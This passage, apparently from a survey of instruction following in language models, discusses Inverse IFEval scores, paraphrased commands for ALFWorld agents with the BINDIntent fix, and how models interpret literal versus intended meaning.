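Some requests are complete and clear but call for an answer unlike those in the training data. Developers usually train models on tidy, correct and readable answers. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists habits that models learn from such answers and gives instructions that reverse them. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, fall into eight types. Some ask for code without comments, some for deliberately wrong answers, and others for advice without lists or paragraph breaks. Language models grade the answers, and they agreed with human experts 98% of the time after the researchers adjusted the grading models and their prompts.

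The table shows English scores for some of the models.

| Model | All types | Code without comments | Unusual format | Wrong answers on purpose | Faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning | 75.7 | 82.9 | 68.4 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 67.2 | 80.1 | 47.5 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 82.9 | 44.8 | 30.8 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 54.2 | 79.7 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
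| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 34.8 |

Code without comments was one of the easier types, even for models that did badly overall. Leaving out comments is a simple, explicit condition, and programmers sometimes ask for it, so the training data may well include examples. Requests for wrong answers are much less common and conflict with training for accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering helps models overcome their habits. The overall scores support this, but the scores for some types of instruction do not. With reasoning, Qwen3-235B did much better at using unusual formats and giving deliberately wrong answers, slightly worse at writing code without comments, and far worse at noticing mistakes in questions. Its score for noticing mistakes fell from 34.8 to 5.9 in English and from 45.2 to 17.0 in Chinese. A model that uses its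 reasoning to find an answer may be less likely to object to the question. Noticing a mistake is also a different skill from following an instruction, so the overall score combines abilities that need not improve together.

The language of the request also had a large effect. The researchers translated the instructions so that the English and Chinese halves would match. When asked for deliberately wrong answers, Qwen3-235B with reasoning scored 58.4 in English and 94.6 in Chinese. The 36-point gap suggests that the model's ability to override a habit depends partly on how the user expresses the request, although translation changes every word and the judges may treat the two languages differently.

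Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked fifth among the models compared on IFEval, but near the bottom on Inverse IFEval. This fits the idea that familiar constraints make models look more adaptable than they are. However, the researchers did not train models with and without the supposed habits, so they cannot show that training caused a particular failure. They compare the instructions to questions in an intelligence test and do not claim that the instructions are meaningful in practice.

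### Another name for the same object

An agent that acts over many steps may also have to interpret a request before it has seen what the request refers to. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. The agent reads what is in view and writes its next action, such as opening a drawer. Like those of the robots described earlier, its training commands came from fixed templates, such as "put a book in sidetable".

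Kim and colleagues reworded 226 commands in 29 ways, changing how the command names the action, the objects or both. Success rates dropped by 21% to 52%, depending on the model. The most successful agent, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. Its lead over Qwen3-14B, a larger model without this training, shrank from 13.7 points to 1.7.

Most of the drop in success rates came from synonyms for objects. The table shows these two models' success rates, averaged over different wordings of the action.

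| Name of the object | Trained 7B agent | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, as in "book" | 89.2 | 77.5 |
| Word added, as in "hardcover book" | 86.8 | 72.9 |
| Synonym, as in "novel" | 12.1 | 31.7 |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter models could still match synonyms to objects. Given a complete list of the objects in ALFWorld, they matched a synonym to the right one nearly 80% of the time, about as often as before training. But during tasks, trained agents picked up the target in only 20% to 56% of the steps in which it was visible when the command used a synonym, compared with over 90% when it used the object's usual name.

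An agent that is looking for a novel and sees something labelled "book" has some reason to keep looking, because an object labelled "novel" could be in the next drawer. "Novel" is also narrower than "book", so a person might keep looking too. The agent's mistake is to keep looking after it has searched most of the room.

Kim and colleagues corrected this without further training. Their program, BINDIntent, compares the name in the command with the objects the agent has seen so far and estimates the likelihood that a better match is still hidden. As that becomes less likely, it replaces the name with the closest label and gives the agent the rewritten command. The trained agent's success with synonyms rose from 12.1% to 57.6%. Like Jie and colleagues' extractor for length limits, the program translates the user's words into words the model can handle, but it also has to determine when it has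 enough information to do so.

When the researchers immediately replaced each name with the closest object in view, the agent's success with synonyms improved to 41.9%, but its success with unchanged names fell from 89.2% to 62.5%. The program could choose too soon, sending the agent after something else when the book was still in a drawer. Laban and colleagues' models had a similar problem in conversation, where an early guess made their later work worse.

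### Literal and intended meaning

Some of the reworded commands have more than one reasonable meaning. "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" is literally a question, and "the sidetable is currently missing a book" is only an observation. Kim and colleagues counted both as commands to move the book, and agents had more trouble with these than with other wordings. But a user who asked the question might have wanted only a yes or no.

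The same problem occurs with constraints. One person in WildIFEval wanted a text improved with sentences "as short as possible". Taken literally, that might mean one-word sentences. When GPT-4o listed the constraints for the benchmark, it rewrote this one as "Maintain short sentences", which is probably what the person meant. GPT-4o had therefore chosen an interpretation before any model was tested.

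Developers have published rules for such cases. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, say that a model should consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. If the meaning is unclear, the model should weigh the likely harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for interpreting instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Both documents would rule out one-word sentences, and both leave the model to judge how far it can depart from the user's words.

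A constraint checker gives a model no credit for judging what the user meant. For example, Jie and colleagues' rule treated "about" a number of tokens as exactly that number. A language model used as a judge can take the user's intention into account, but it then scores responses against its own interpretation of the request.

A model can avoid guessing by asking a question, but this adds a message to the conversation. The extra message is worthwhile when someone asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, because the model can't answer without more information. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, models often offered a solution instead of asking a question, even though the simulated user would have replied with a useful detail. Telling the models in a system prompt that the request might be incomplete raised scores by only about 1%. A model can also state an assumption and go ahead, which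 is often more convenient for the user, but this works only if it drops the assumption when a later message contradicts it.
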